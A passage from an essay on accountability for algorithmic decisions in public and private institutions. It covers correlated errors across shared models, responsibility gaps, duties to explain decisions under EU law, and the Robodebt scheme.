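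Bank customers and benefit claimants can't check most of this themselves. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that assessing a model's reliability takes statistical expertise, and that reliability concerns the model's overall record, not the individual decision someone wants to contest. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, conclude that people who act on computational results typically need institutions that divide the work of checking them.

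### Mechanics, airlines and auditors

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust* (2024), the political scientist Keith Dowding and the economist Brad Taylor start from those institutions. They use principal–agent theory, which economists developed to study delegation. A principal, such as a car owner, gives a task to an agent, such as a mechanic, who knows more about it. The mechanic may do unnecessary work, and watching closely enough to rule this out could take the owner as much effort as doing the repair.

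An algorithm can depart from what its user wants even though it has no wish to cheat. Dowding and Taylor imagine a program that seems to have learned someone's taste for action films but has really learned to pick films whose pictures show flames or damaged buildings. The company that supplies a program may also have its own interests, such as steering customers towards products with a higher markup.

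People who buy coffee from a stranger rely on food-safety standards, trading laws and competition between cafés as well as on the barista. Airline passengers rely on institutions that oversee how companies build, maintain and fly aircraft. Dowding and Taylor want similar arrangements for algorithms. Unlike an aircraft, a large neural network cannot be understood by inspection, even by experts, so auditors would test it from outside, much as the scoring office's auditor did. They would then publish ratings simple enough for users to choose between competing products.

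This account complements computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek describe what would make a result trustworthy, and Dowding and Taylor consider who would have a reason to find out and tell everyone else. But Dowding and Taylor limit their account to users who have some say in whether to adopt an algorithm. A bank can change its supplier, but a business applying for a loan has no say in which algorithm the bank uses. The bank's interests protect the applicant only in part, because the bank sees its losses on bad loans but not the profit it misses by wrongly refusing a loan.

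### When the guidance stops working

Ferreira concedes that people who don't know why guidance works are bad at extending it to new cases. A child who avoids the stove only because a parent said so, for example, has no reason to be careful with a hot iron. A manager who discovers that customer reviews affect the loan model's output, but not how much, may be unable to use the discovery, and one who wrongly believes that reviews determine the output is worse off still. Ferreira also mentions programs for diagnosing skin cancer that associated cancer with rulers in photographs, because rulers appeared more often beside cancerous lesions. A doctor would need to know this, and not just the programs' accuracy, to expect trouble at a clinic that puts a ruler in every picture.

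Someone who understands how a process works can foresee a failure that its record won't show until something has gone wrong. Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttle's record of safe returns, all from warmer launches, gave nobody a reason to object to a cold one. The engineers who did object had some idea of what cold does to rubber seals.

With loans, the record is also late and incomplete. If businesses usually take a year or two to get into difficulty, a model that began misjudging them this spring would look fine until at least next year. The bank also never learns whether the businesses it refused would have repaid, so a model that started rejecting sound applicants could keep an excellent repayment record.

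Developers often respond to declining performance by retraining the model, which can create a problem that Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls update opacity. Suppose a doctor enters the details of two patients who are alike in every relevant respect, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. The doctor doesn't know what changed, and the newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better. Hatherley cites research by Bansal and colleagues showing that updates can upset users' sense of when to rely on a system, so that users and system together do worse until the users adjust. A change of staff can disrupt an office in much the same way, although colleagues can ask a new clerk why a familiar kind of claim is now going to review.

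### Old records and new conditions

A good track record is evidence that a process will work well in conditions like those in which it worked before. Hatherley describes several ways a hospital's conditions might change. Wealthier people may move into the area and bring different patterns of disease, or a celebrity's diagnosis may prompt many more people to ask for a test. Even new record-keeping software can reduce a model's accuracy by arranging the same information differently.

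Moving a system to another place can have the same effect. Durán cites Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments, which did well in the American market. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the best judgement of local doctors. The doctors were not necessarily right, but Durán takes the case to show that a system may be reliable only locally. The kidney models present a further difficulty, since models with equally good records can still behave differently when conditions change.

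A track record can mislead even when nothing has changed. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications, 9,000 from established businesses and 1,000 from market traders. The model judges 97% of the established businesses correctly but only 77% of the traders, or 95% overall. The bank's loan officers judge 93% of each group correctly. The model has the better overall record, but a loan officer is more likely to judge a trader correctly. Hatherley points out that comparisons at different levels, such as the whole population or one group of patients, can favour different decision-makers, and that there may be no obvious reason to prefer one level.

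People have the same problem. A loan officer who has only worked in a boom may judge businesses poorly in a recession. The long testing on varied groups that Da Silva demands would reduce the problem for both people and machines, but nobody can test under conditions that have not yet occurred.

### Ten offices and one model

Even a model with a low and stable error rate can cause harm if many institutions use it. Suppose ten offices each wrongly refuse 10% of the eligible people who apply. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse the same eligible person is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model and it wrongly refuses the same people at every office, the chance is 10%.

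In an intermediate case, every office could misjudge the same 5% of eligible people, perhaps because something unusual in their files misleads everyone, and make its other errors independently. The results for 10,000 eligible people who apply to all ten offices are as follows.

| Errors | Wrong refusals at each office | People refused at least once | People refused everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,000 | About 6,500 | Practically none |
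| Half shared | 1,000 | About 4,500 | 500 |
| Fully shared | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An auditor who examined one office at a time would find the same error rate in every case. When offices make the same errors, fewer people are refused at least once, but some of those who are refused have no other office to turn to.

The figure of one in ten billion is too favourable to human institutions, because their errors are not independent either. Clerks in different towns may use the same manual and training course, and Lipsky's work suggests that offices under similar pressure will develop similar routines. Redlining shut whole neighbourhoods out of ordinary credit without machine learning. Real offices probably fall somewhere in the middle of the table.

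Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared algorithm excludes more people. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, 10 will be left without one however the firms choose. A candidate rejected by one firm may still be hired by another, because once the first firm has hired its top choice, the next firm may hire the runner-up. A shared algorithm may also make discrimination easier to detect, since all the outcomes come from a single ranking.

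They accept that the worry is justified if every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold, but they think hiring doesn't work that way. Benefits roughly do, because paying one eligible claimant doesn't use up another's place. Claimants usually can't apply to several offices, so their nearest equivalent to a second application is an appeal. If the official who hears it relies on the same model, the second opinion adds little to the first.

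Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that separate algorithms can bring more information to a set of decisions than one can. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, models two firms choosing between their own methods and a more accurate algorithm that both can use. Each firm may do better with the shared algorithm whatever the other does, yet their hires may be weaker on average than if both had kept their own methods. Combining many algorithms into one could recover the lost information, though Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical.

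### How alike the models are

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that over 60% of the Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used the same service to screen résumés. Recent evidence suggests that buying from different suppliers does less than one would expect to solve the problem of employers sharing a tool.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

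The researchers also had 20 models rate résumés, and simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none. When each firm used a model drawn at random from the 20, the share was still about 20%. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so the figure may include justified rejections as well as shared errors. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found jobs were more likely to get one they wanted if the firms shared a model.

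Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked for the source of the agreement. They asked ten models from ten developers to choose between pairs of invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations, and counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the models usually preferred the other one. If the models had chosen at random, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded. The share was 5.6% for the models' base versions, trained only to predict text, and 17.3% after the further training that turns such models into usable assistants.

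Most of the increase seems to have come from the models' growing agreement about qualifications, which is what an employer would want. But 20.1% of candidates over 40 were excluded, compared with 14.5% of those under 40, and the further training had shifted choices against older people in eight of the ten models. All ten models were small enough to run on a single chip and were given short profiles rather than full résumés, so the rates may differ for the systems employers use.

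Bone and colleagues contrast this uniformity with the finding by Kline and colleagues that discrimination varied widely between American employers. The contrast is suggestive, but the two studies measured different things. Kline and colleagues compared how each company treated groups of applicants, and could not tell whether the same person would have been rejected everywhere. To find out whether models' decisions are more uniform than those of the recruiters they replace, researchers would need to give both the same candidates, then compare how many were rejected by every model with how many were rejected by every recruiter.

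## Who answers for a decision and what explanation is owed

Someone wrongly refused by ten offices may find nobody to blame, even if every office can say which model it used and who approved it. The standards claim is partly about this problem, because people demand explanations largely to make somebody answer for bad decisions. If somebody always answers for an office's decisions but nobody can answer for a model's, an explanation from the model will be worth less than the same explanation from the office.

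### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. He called this the problem of many hands. Thompson preferred to judge officials one at a time, holding them responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. The familiar alternatives are to blame everybody in the organisation, which treats the person who objected like the person who gave the order, or to blame whoever is in charge, even though a minister may have had no means of knowing what a distant office was doing.

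Suppose a trader in the clerks' town loses a home because of a six-week fraud review. The clerk who flagged the claim was imitating colleagues, the supervisor who started the habit retired long ago, and the manager never counted the reviews. Each has a partial excuse, though the manager's is weak because managers can be expected to count reviews. The blame they each deserve may still add up to less than the harm seems to call for, and this shortfall is called a responsibility gap.

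In *On Violence*, Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" because it leaves no person or group to hold responsible. She thought violence becomes more attractive to people who have nobody to argue with or complain to. Real Life's *Rule by Nobody* quotes the passage and extends her point to algorithms, which nobody can shame or persuade. Arendt's phrase overstates the trader's difficulty in the clerks' office, where there are several people to accuse but none of them did very much.

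### Machines that learn

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in AI ethics in 2004. In a passage that List quotes, Matthias observes that the maker or operator of a machine traditionally answers for what it does. He argues that the maker or operator of a learning machine cannot in principle predict its behaviour, and so cannot be morally responsible or liable for it. In his view, society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept the gap.

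The two problems have different causes. Thompson's arises because many people each contribute a little. Matthias's could arise with only one person, since a programmer who built and ran a fraud model alone might still be unable to foresee what it would do. Real systems often have both problems, because several teams share the work on a model that none of them can fully predict.

List doubts that unpredictability is a sufficient excuse. A person who lets an unfamiliar dog loose in a playground cannot predict whether it will bite, but deserves blame for taking the risk. Likewise, the scoring office's managers may not have foreseen that irregular income would count against traders, but they knew that a model trained on old cases might treat some group badly, and they could have compared the referral rates. The excuse is better for a machine that keeps learning after release than for one whose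 weights stay fixed while the office tests it.

### The ferry company

List nevertheless thinks that some gaps will remain, and he uses a disaster that didn't involve AI to explain what to do about them. In 1987 the Herald of Free Enterprise, a passenger ferry, sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had terrible safety procedures and was careless at every level. Yet nobody was held as legally responsible as the deaths seemed to warrant. The legal process focused on finding guilty individuals, but much of the fault lay in how the company worked as a whole. List takes the example from Philip Pettit, with whom he proved the theorem about group judgements.

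When a company's carelessness sinks a ferry, List favours holding the company responsible in addition to any guilty members. He argues that a company is an agent, with goals that it acts on, and that a person who ran a ferry so carelessly would certainly be responsible. A storm that sinks a ferry leaves nobody to blame because there is no agent behind it. List admits that wanting somebody to blame is not a sufficient reason to hold something responsible, since blaming a hurricane doesn't make it responsible. A responsible agent must be able to judge whether its options are right or wrong and act on that judgement. It must also have the information it needs to judge, or reasonable access to it, and it must control its choice.

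List thinks well-run companies can meet these conditions through procedures such as ethics committees. Outsiders can then challenge a company's conduct and get a reasoned reply, which makes the company what Pettit calls "conversable". List sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet the conditions too, though he did not think the systems of 2021 did. The people involved would still answer for operating, authorising or designing the system. But he compares designers to parents, who help to shape their children and do not normally answer for what those children do as adults. The comparison fits AI systems better than companies, because people make up a company but only cause an AI system to exist and run.

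List would let powerful companies operate in high-stakes settings only if they are fit to bear responsibility. For AI systems, he would alternatively let legal representatives take full responsibility, with assets or insurance to pay for any harm. Another possibility is strict liability, under which owners or operators pay even if they were not at fault. Either arrangement would stop a firm from handing its risky decisions to a machine and then blaming the algorithm.

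Language models have become very good at discussing right and wrong, so they may seem open to reasoning. But a user who persuades a model that it acted wrongly has usually changed only that conversation, whereas a company that accepts a criticism can rewrite its procedures. A developer could retrain the model in response to complaints, but then it would be the developer who responded to the criticism.

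### Penalties

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that responsibility in a bureaucracy must always rest with people. They say a democratic bureaucracy is legitimate because its officials answer through a chain of superiors to elected politicians. That chain depends on penalties, which affect people because they mind losing their rank, their freedom or years of their lives, and nobody can simply switch that aversion off. Developers can build an AI system that responds to penalties, but they can just as easily remove the response or delete the system's memory of the penalty. Taking a faulty model out of service may protect the public, but Schmitz and Bryson do not consider it a punishment.

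They warn that treating a model as responsible creates an "ethics sink", a responsibility gap that people overlook because they have assigned responsibility to something that cannot bear it. They attribute such sinks to how people design the technology and the institution. They recommend keeping lines of human accountability clear and fair, letting staff verify that a system is working correctly, and using AI only where it does not undermine a bureaucracy's legitimacy or the long-term stability the bureaucracy provides.

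People can check a model's output without understanding the model. If a program marks the points on which two documents disagree, a reader with both documents can check its work. A fraud score is harder to check, because an official cannot tell whether a claim is fraudulent just by reading it. Checking one score may require the investigation that the score was meant to replace, though the office can still check the model's overall record.

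The argument about penalties is a stronger objection to holding machines responsible than to holding companies responsible. A company feels nothing either, but a fine takes money from its owners and may lead to its managers losing their jobs. Fining a model would work only if somebody else paid, which amounts to List's arrangement with legal representatives.

However, insisting on human responsibility does not guarantee that there will be enough of it. The ferry company was made up of people, and the gap still arose. Naming someone to fill a gap can also be unfair. List cites Robert Sparrow's argument that an officer held responsible for an autonomous weapon could be held entirely responsible for actions they had no control over.

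Naming people in advance reduces both difficulties. If a ministry gives one official the job of comparing referral rates every month, the data to do it and the authority to suspend the model, that official cannot later plead ignorance or lack of control. Nobody in the clerks' office had the job of counting either, so it needs such an official just as much, and the case for equal standards on this point is strong.

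### Three explanations for one trader

Philosophers disagree about who the person in charge owes an explanation to. Kate Vredenburgh defends a right that belongs to individuals, who need explanations to stand up for their own interests. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, adds a duty to the whole political community. He imagines a state that uses its power well but in complete secrecy. Lazar argues that because its citizens cannot tell whether the state is treating them as equals, they are not in a relationship of equality with it. On his account, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether those in power are keeping to their limits and have the authority they claim. The scoring office would then owe the town an explanation even if no trader complained.

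The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk compares three kinds of explanation in *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*. They might apply to the trader as follows.

| Kind of explanation | What the office might say | What people could do with it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account of the mechanism | Irregular income added 0.3 to the score | Experts could look for errors | Whether irregular income should count |
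| What would have changed the result | With steadier income, the claim would not have gone to review | The trader could try to change it | Why the office uses this rule |
| System-level justification | The office accepted more delays to honest claims in order to catch more fraud, and traders bear most of the delays | The public could object and hold someone responsible | Why this trader's claim went to review |

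Pamuk thinks the first kind of explanation mainly empowers experts. It usually comes from a simpler model that only approximates the real one, and somebody, often the company that built the system, has to interpret it for officials and the public. Even unusual openness may not help. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a model to score children's risk of maltreatment. It has published much of its data and commissioned outside evaluations, but researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased. According to Pamuk, county officials have not defended their aims in a public forum accessible to the affected families.

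The second kind gives people something to act on, but it can give the state more power over their private lives. Pamuk imagines a system that tells parents to move home or seek mental health treatment if they want to keep their child. They could hardly refuse, and they would not know why the change should matter. Social workers make similar demands, but parents can argue with them, and the demands are more likely to make sense.

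Pamuk thinks officials may be unable to make intuitive sense of a model's individual decisions or the rule behind them. She argues that they should concentrate instead on justifying the goal they set for the model, how well training served that goal, and the system's effects on society. She calls this a system-level justification. In her view, existing law cannot settle whether such a system is justified, so officials should appeal to political values that citizens can dispute.

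### The A-level grades

Her clearest example is an algorithm with no learned component. When the British government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide many university places, because of the pandemic, it used a formula to predict the grades. The formula drew on each school's past results, teachers' rankings of their pupils, and earlier exam results. Almost 40% of pupils received lower grades than they expected, and good pupils at large state schools lost the most.

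A simplified example shows why the second kind of explanation would have been inadequate. Suppose two of a school's 20 pupils usually get an A, so the formula gives an A to the two highest-ranked pupils. A teacher could truthfully tell any lower-ranked pupil that they would have got an A if they had ranked second. But one pupil can move up only if another moves down, so the class will get two As however hard the pupils work. The teacher's explanation doesn't reveal that limit.

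In Pamuk's view, the government's account of its purposes and their effects was what helped. The government had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results close to those of previous years, and people could see which schools had lost out as a result. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant left their posts. According to Pamuk, the formula broke no law, so checking it against existing rules would not have uncovered the unfairness that made people angry.

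It is hard to know how much of the anger came from the government's explanation and how much from the grades, which pupils could compare with their teachers' predictions. Officials could explain how the formula treated schools because people had written it. Officials using a trained model might have to count the results to discover that traders were losing out, but they could still say what they had trained the model to predict, where they had set the cut-off and who suffered from its mistakes. But a pupil about to lose a university place needed a correct grade more than a justification of the system.

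Buijsman (2026) concludes in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that the decision needs explaining, not the model. An official could use an opaque score to choose which claims to read, find mismatched dates in one, and give those dates as the reason for a review. But an official who only approves the model's choices has no such reason to give.

### The duty to give reasons

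Another argument for explaining individual decisions is that officials who give reasons treat people as capable of understanding and judging what the state does to them. The legal scholars Sarid and Ben-Zvi make this argument in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*. They hold that something of value is lost when an agency relies on a prediction that nobody can explain or independently verify, though they accept that a more accurate service may be worth the loss. Their argument does not cover systems whose answers people can check for themselves, such as a program that matches a face to a photograph.

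One reply is that developers can explain a model's design even if nobody can explain its output. Sarid and Ben-Zvi imagine an administrator who refuses an applicant benefits and, when asked why, explains only who appointed her, under which laws, and how carefully she avoids bias. Her answer may be true and useful, but it doesn't give the reason for the refusal. They think a description of a model's training data and architecture has the same defect.

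Sarid and Ben-Zvi also reject the equal opacity argument, which holds that human decisions are as opaque as those of AI systems. A person who avoids a cake because she wrongly believes it contains milk, which she cannot digest, has a reason that others can understand and correct. Her brain chemistry also helps explain what she did, but it is not a reason for or against eating the cake. Administrative law is concerned with the considerations that persuaded an official. Since people can usually report these, Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue, human decisions are not black boxes in the sense that matters to a court.

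The choice blindness experiment makes "usually" less certain, because people can sincerely report a consideration that did not persuade them. Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that mistakes about one's reasons don't make human reasoning inscrutable, and that courts have ways to test suspicious explanations. A false reason can also be challenged on its merits. If a clerk cites mismatched dates but the dates match, the trader can win without finding out what the clerk really thought.

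Sarid and Ben-Zvi's standard applies to people too. A clerk who says only that a claim looked wrong gives the trader no more to argue with than a score of 0.8 does. They allow agencies to act without direct reasons in some conditions, such as when several options are equally defensible on the facts. They do not think this exception covers a model, because its users claim that the evidence favours one answer.

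Sarid and Ben-Zvi also worry about how these losses accumulate. Max Weber described modern life as disenchanted, meaning that people believe they could find an explanation for anything around them if they wanted to. If inscrutable predictions affected enough decisions about benefits, bail and visas, citizens might lose that belief about their own government. Sarid and Ben-Zvi call this only a potential danger and say it is hard to tell at what point it would arise.

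### When secrecy serves the decision-maker

An office can also refuse to explain what it understands, saying that fraudsters would exploit the information or that the model is a trade secret. *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) proposes requiring evidence for such claims. It treats public agencies, and private firms that make decisions affecting people's rights, as agents of the public who may use secrecy to hide carelessness or bias.

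The test starts with the pattern of errors, which an office can publish without revealing its formula. For example, investigators could check a random sample of the claims the scoring office passed and estimate how much fraud it missed.

| | Self-employed | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Sent to review | 300 | 400 |
| Fraud found in review | 30 | 110 |
| Fraud missed | 20 | 90 |
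| Honest claimants sent to review | 270 of 950 (28%) | 290 of 3,800 (8%) |

The model classifies 87% of all claims correctly. Fraud is equally common in the two groups, at 5%, but an honest self-employed claimant is almost four times as likely to face a review as an honest claimant in the other group. Under the test, a disparity like this creates a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the office would have to rebut. The office also misses 110 of the 250 frauds. When a decision-maker tolerates many undeserved benefits and then resists disclosure for fear of creating more, Cofone and Strandburg see grounds for suspicion, though not proof.

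Cofone and Strandburg think accurate systems have the best case for trade secrecy, because somebody may have invested heavily in them. They see little reason to keep inaccurate systems secret at all. Accurate systems are seldom easy to cheat. If a charity hires people who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years, applicants who don't care about the work are unlikely to fake that record. A charity that asks for a single ten-hour stint will attract people who want only the job, but that is a poor test of commitment anyway. Some accurate systems can still be cheated. If the police identify gang members by who visits a hideout, the gang can move once it finds out.

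Error patterns can be hard to measure, since an office that never checks the claims it approves cannot know which ones it approved by mistake. But the test works in both the clerks' office and the scoring office. Cofone and Strandburg observe that nearly every decision process, automated or not, relies on an approximation of the ideal criteria.

An American case shows how much ordinary records can reveal. Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* describes nH Predict, a system that UnitedHealth's subsidiary used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Journalists found that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predictions. A Senate investigation found that refusals of such care more than doubled after the system came into use. According to a lawsuit, about nine in ten appealed refusals were reversed, but fewer than one patient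 in 500 appealed. In March 2026 a federal court ordered the company to hand over policies, training materials and other internal documents.

Patients with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, so the reversals don't show that nine in ten of all refusals were wrong. They do justify asking what was happening to patients who didn't appeal. Explaining how the model worked would also not have revealed the managers' 1% target, which was a decision about how to use the predictions.

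### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the credit company had to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

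The court therefore accepted the kind of explanation that Pamuk thinks leaves people dependent, provided it is informative enough, and did not require a justification of the whole system. The court came closer to Cofone and Strandburg's position on secrecy. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

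This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if someone else relies heavily on it. The trader might have a claim under this rule if officials in the scoring office approved every referral automatically, but probably not if they judged each case themselves.

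The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because Article 86 also applies when a person makes the decision using the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk. Someone the decision significantly harms can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The list includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits, though whether that covers a fraud score is debatable.

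Under the Act, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. However, amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would delay the rules on classifying systems as high-risk, until as late as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. People could then have a right to an explanation for more than a year before any system clearly fell under it.

### What human officials owe

Human officials also have duties to explain their decisions, but these are less consistent than the equal opacity debate might suggest. Sarid and Ben-Zvi report that administrative law in England and Wales imposes no general duty to give reasons. Statutes often require reasons for decisions about individuals, and courts require reasons when they could not otherwise scrutinise a decision. One appeal judge said in 2017 that officials should generally give reasons unless they have a proper justification for withholding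 them. American courts examine whether an agency considered the relevant factors and whether it made a clear error of judgement.

When a duty attaches to a decision, it applies whether a person or a machine makes the decision. A department that must give reasons for refusing benefits must still give them if it uses a model. American credit law likewise requires lenders to give rejected loan applicants the reasons, whether a loan officer or a program assessed the application.

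When a duty to explain applies only to automated decisions, people who make the same decisions face a weaker one. The right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would not apply to a clerk who assessed the same customer by hand, and Article 86 would not apply to a decision made without AI. In other respects people face stronger duties, because an inquiry can summon and cross-examine them and an employer can dismiss them.

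The stricter rules for automation are easiest to defend when one model serves hundreds of offices or is much easier to test than a clerk. Protecting the trader is a weaker reason for them, because the trader waits just as long in either town. Neither European right would entitle the trader to the figures in the error table, which are the best evidence of unequal treatment in both offices.

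## AI systems used inside institutions

The clerks and the model in the two benefits offices are easy to compare because they are in separate towns. But a public body that adopts a model usually keeps its clerks, files and unwritten practices. Britain's benefits ministry, for example, uses both a model and officials to check requests for advance payments. If a claimant there cannot find out why something happened, the obstacle may be the model, the office or the way the office uses the model.

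### Why bureaucracies create opacity

In the essay on learning from failure, Schliesser argues that AI intensifies a much older problem. He begins with Rousseau's remark that a ruler cannot be everywhere. Rulers therefore appoint officials, whose records make a population easier to survey. But no ruler can follow everything the officials do, so governments also hire specialists, inspectors and auditors, and somebody has to keep track of them too. Schliesser concludes that managing ignorance, including ignorance that government itself has produced, has been central to governing since the eighteenth century.

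Courts are one of the places where the state checks its facts. When people disagree about who owns a field, a court settles the matter slowly and expensively, and others then rely on its ruling without repeating the inquiry. Schliesser thinks this helps explain why judges have been so critical of mistakes caused by language models, since those mistakes undermine that checking.

A language model can replace a step that people could follow, and the organisation may then redesign the rest of the process around it. For example, a clerk might summarise each disputed claim for a supervisor, who can ask what the clerk left out. If a language model writes the summaries instead, the supervisor loses that check. The office may then stop asking clerks to keep notes, because the model can read the raw file, and an auditor a year later will have no notes to consult. Schliesser calls this intensification,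 because the original processes were themselves attempts to manage opacity.

He expects organisations to respond with more checks, which will create more opacity and lead to further checks, though costs and politics will limit the growth. People who can do the checking may also become scarce as their skills decline.

Schliesser also expects people to learn less from failures, because a language model's mistakes are so hard to trace. His teacher George Smith, a philosopher who also investigated turbine failures, pointed out that in aviation, a cause can be worth guarding against simply because investigators can't rule it out. That is practical when they have three or four possible causes left, but they may have hundreds when a language model has read a 50-page case file, unless they can rerun the case.

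### Models and human experts

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran replied that much of this opacity resembles the opacity of relying on human experts. A minister who acts on an epidemiologist's advice cannot retrace the reasoning either. Easwaran added that earlier computerisation had made things more transparent, so language models are in a sense reversing that trend instead of intensifying an old problem.

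Schliesser accepted the likeness to experts and said it was part of his argument. He disputed the history, because attempts to remove opacity with computers have generally created other kinds of opacity. Many databases meant to make things transparent now have almost nobody who can preserve them. A reader of an earlier version of his essay was more hopeful and suggested that language models could make arcane systems, such as America's Social Security database, easier to understand.

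Easwaran's comparison works best for the person who takes the advice. An institution usually has further reasons to rely on its experts, such as their training and their colleagues' criticism. Another reader objected that people who want to use language models often assume they need no equivalent for the models. An operations researcher added that companies don't train these models for the problems an office gives them, and can change the products without warning.

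Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Amsterdam's fraud model show how much opacity an office can produce by itself, and what can happen when it adds a learned model. None of them involved language models, so they cannot show whether Schliesser is right about language models.

### Robodebt

Australia's government began the Robodebt scheme in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. People's benefits depended on their earnings in each fortnight. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) explains that the program took each person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year, and compared it with their fortnightly benefit records.

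Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A casual worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, and claims the benefit only while out of work. The worker is entitled to the full $600 in those fortnights and owes nothing. But averaging the year's income of $26,000 over 26 fortnights gives $1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit to $150. The worker then appears to have been overpaid by $450 in each of the 13 fortnights without work, and so to owe $5,850.

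Robodebt averaged people's incomes, a calculation that anyone can follow and that was not learned from data. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* noted that Robodebt was not technically an AI system. According to LSJ, an Australian law journal, officials had averaged incomes before, but "relatively seldom", usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence. The government planned to apply the new scheme to more than 850,000 cases. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later found the method inaccurate and unlawful.

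The formula's weakness soon became known. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the inquiry, dates heavy public criticism to the end of 2016, yet the scheme continued for almost three more years. Officials had more success hiding the legal advice the Department of Social Services received in 2014 that averaging would require a change in the law.

Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, knew of this advice but intentionally misled Social Services officials during work on a Cabinet submission in 2015. In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry and asked for documents, including legal advice. The Department of Human Services withheld some of them, according to the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives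 evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that another senior official, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to, partly by leaving out the 2014 advice.

The Ombudsman's report that year did not raise concerns about the legality of averaging. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the report gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy". The report therefore made the legal problem harder to see, even though the Ombudsman's office existed to uncover such problems. The commission also found that the acting Ombudsman should have doubted the scheme's lawfulness himself.

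Legal advice could also go unseen without anyone lying, because lawyers and officials left it in draft. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that they either finalise such advice within three months or record why they have not. Neilson (2023), in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, adds that in September 2017 the Social Services legal team sought advice to justify averaging when others were already questioning whether it was lawful. Reading the formula would not have revealed any of this.

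In November 2019, while a challenge was before the Federal Court, the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone. The full story took much longer to emerge. The Royal Commission, set up in 2022, heard 115 witnesses and obtained 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The National Anti-Corruption Commission then took evidence from more than 40 witnesses. In 2026 it found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared four others. A sealed chapter of the Royal Commission's report was also released that year, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*.

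IDM's article presents the need for a "human in the loop" as the inquiry's key message, but many people were already involved in the scheme, and some of them knew about the legal advice and concealed it. The Royal Commission also recommends making algorithms available to independent experts. That might have brought criticism sooner, but the scheme continued through almost three years of criticism. The Commission's proposals on legal advice and on publishing important tribunal rulings deal more directly with what went wrong.

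The 57 recommendations also fit Schliesser's prediction that opacity makes institutions multiply, although the opacity that prompted them came from people. The recommendations include a body to audit automated decisions, a revived Administrative Review Council and a log of the Ombudsman's communications with departments under investigation.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

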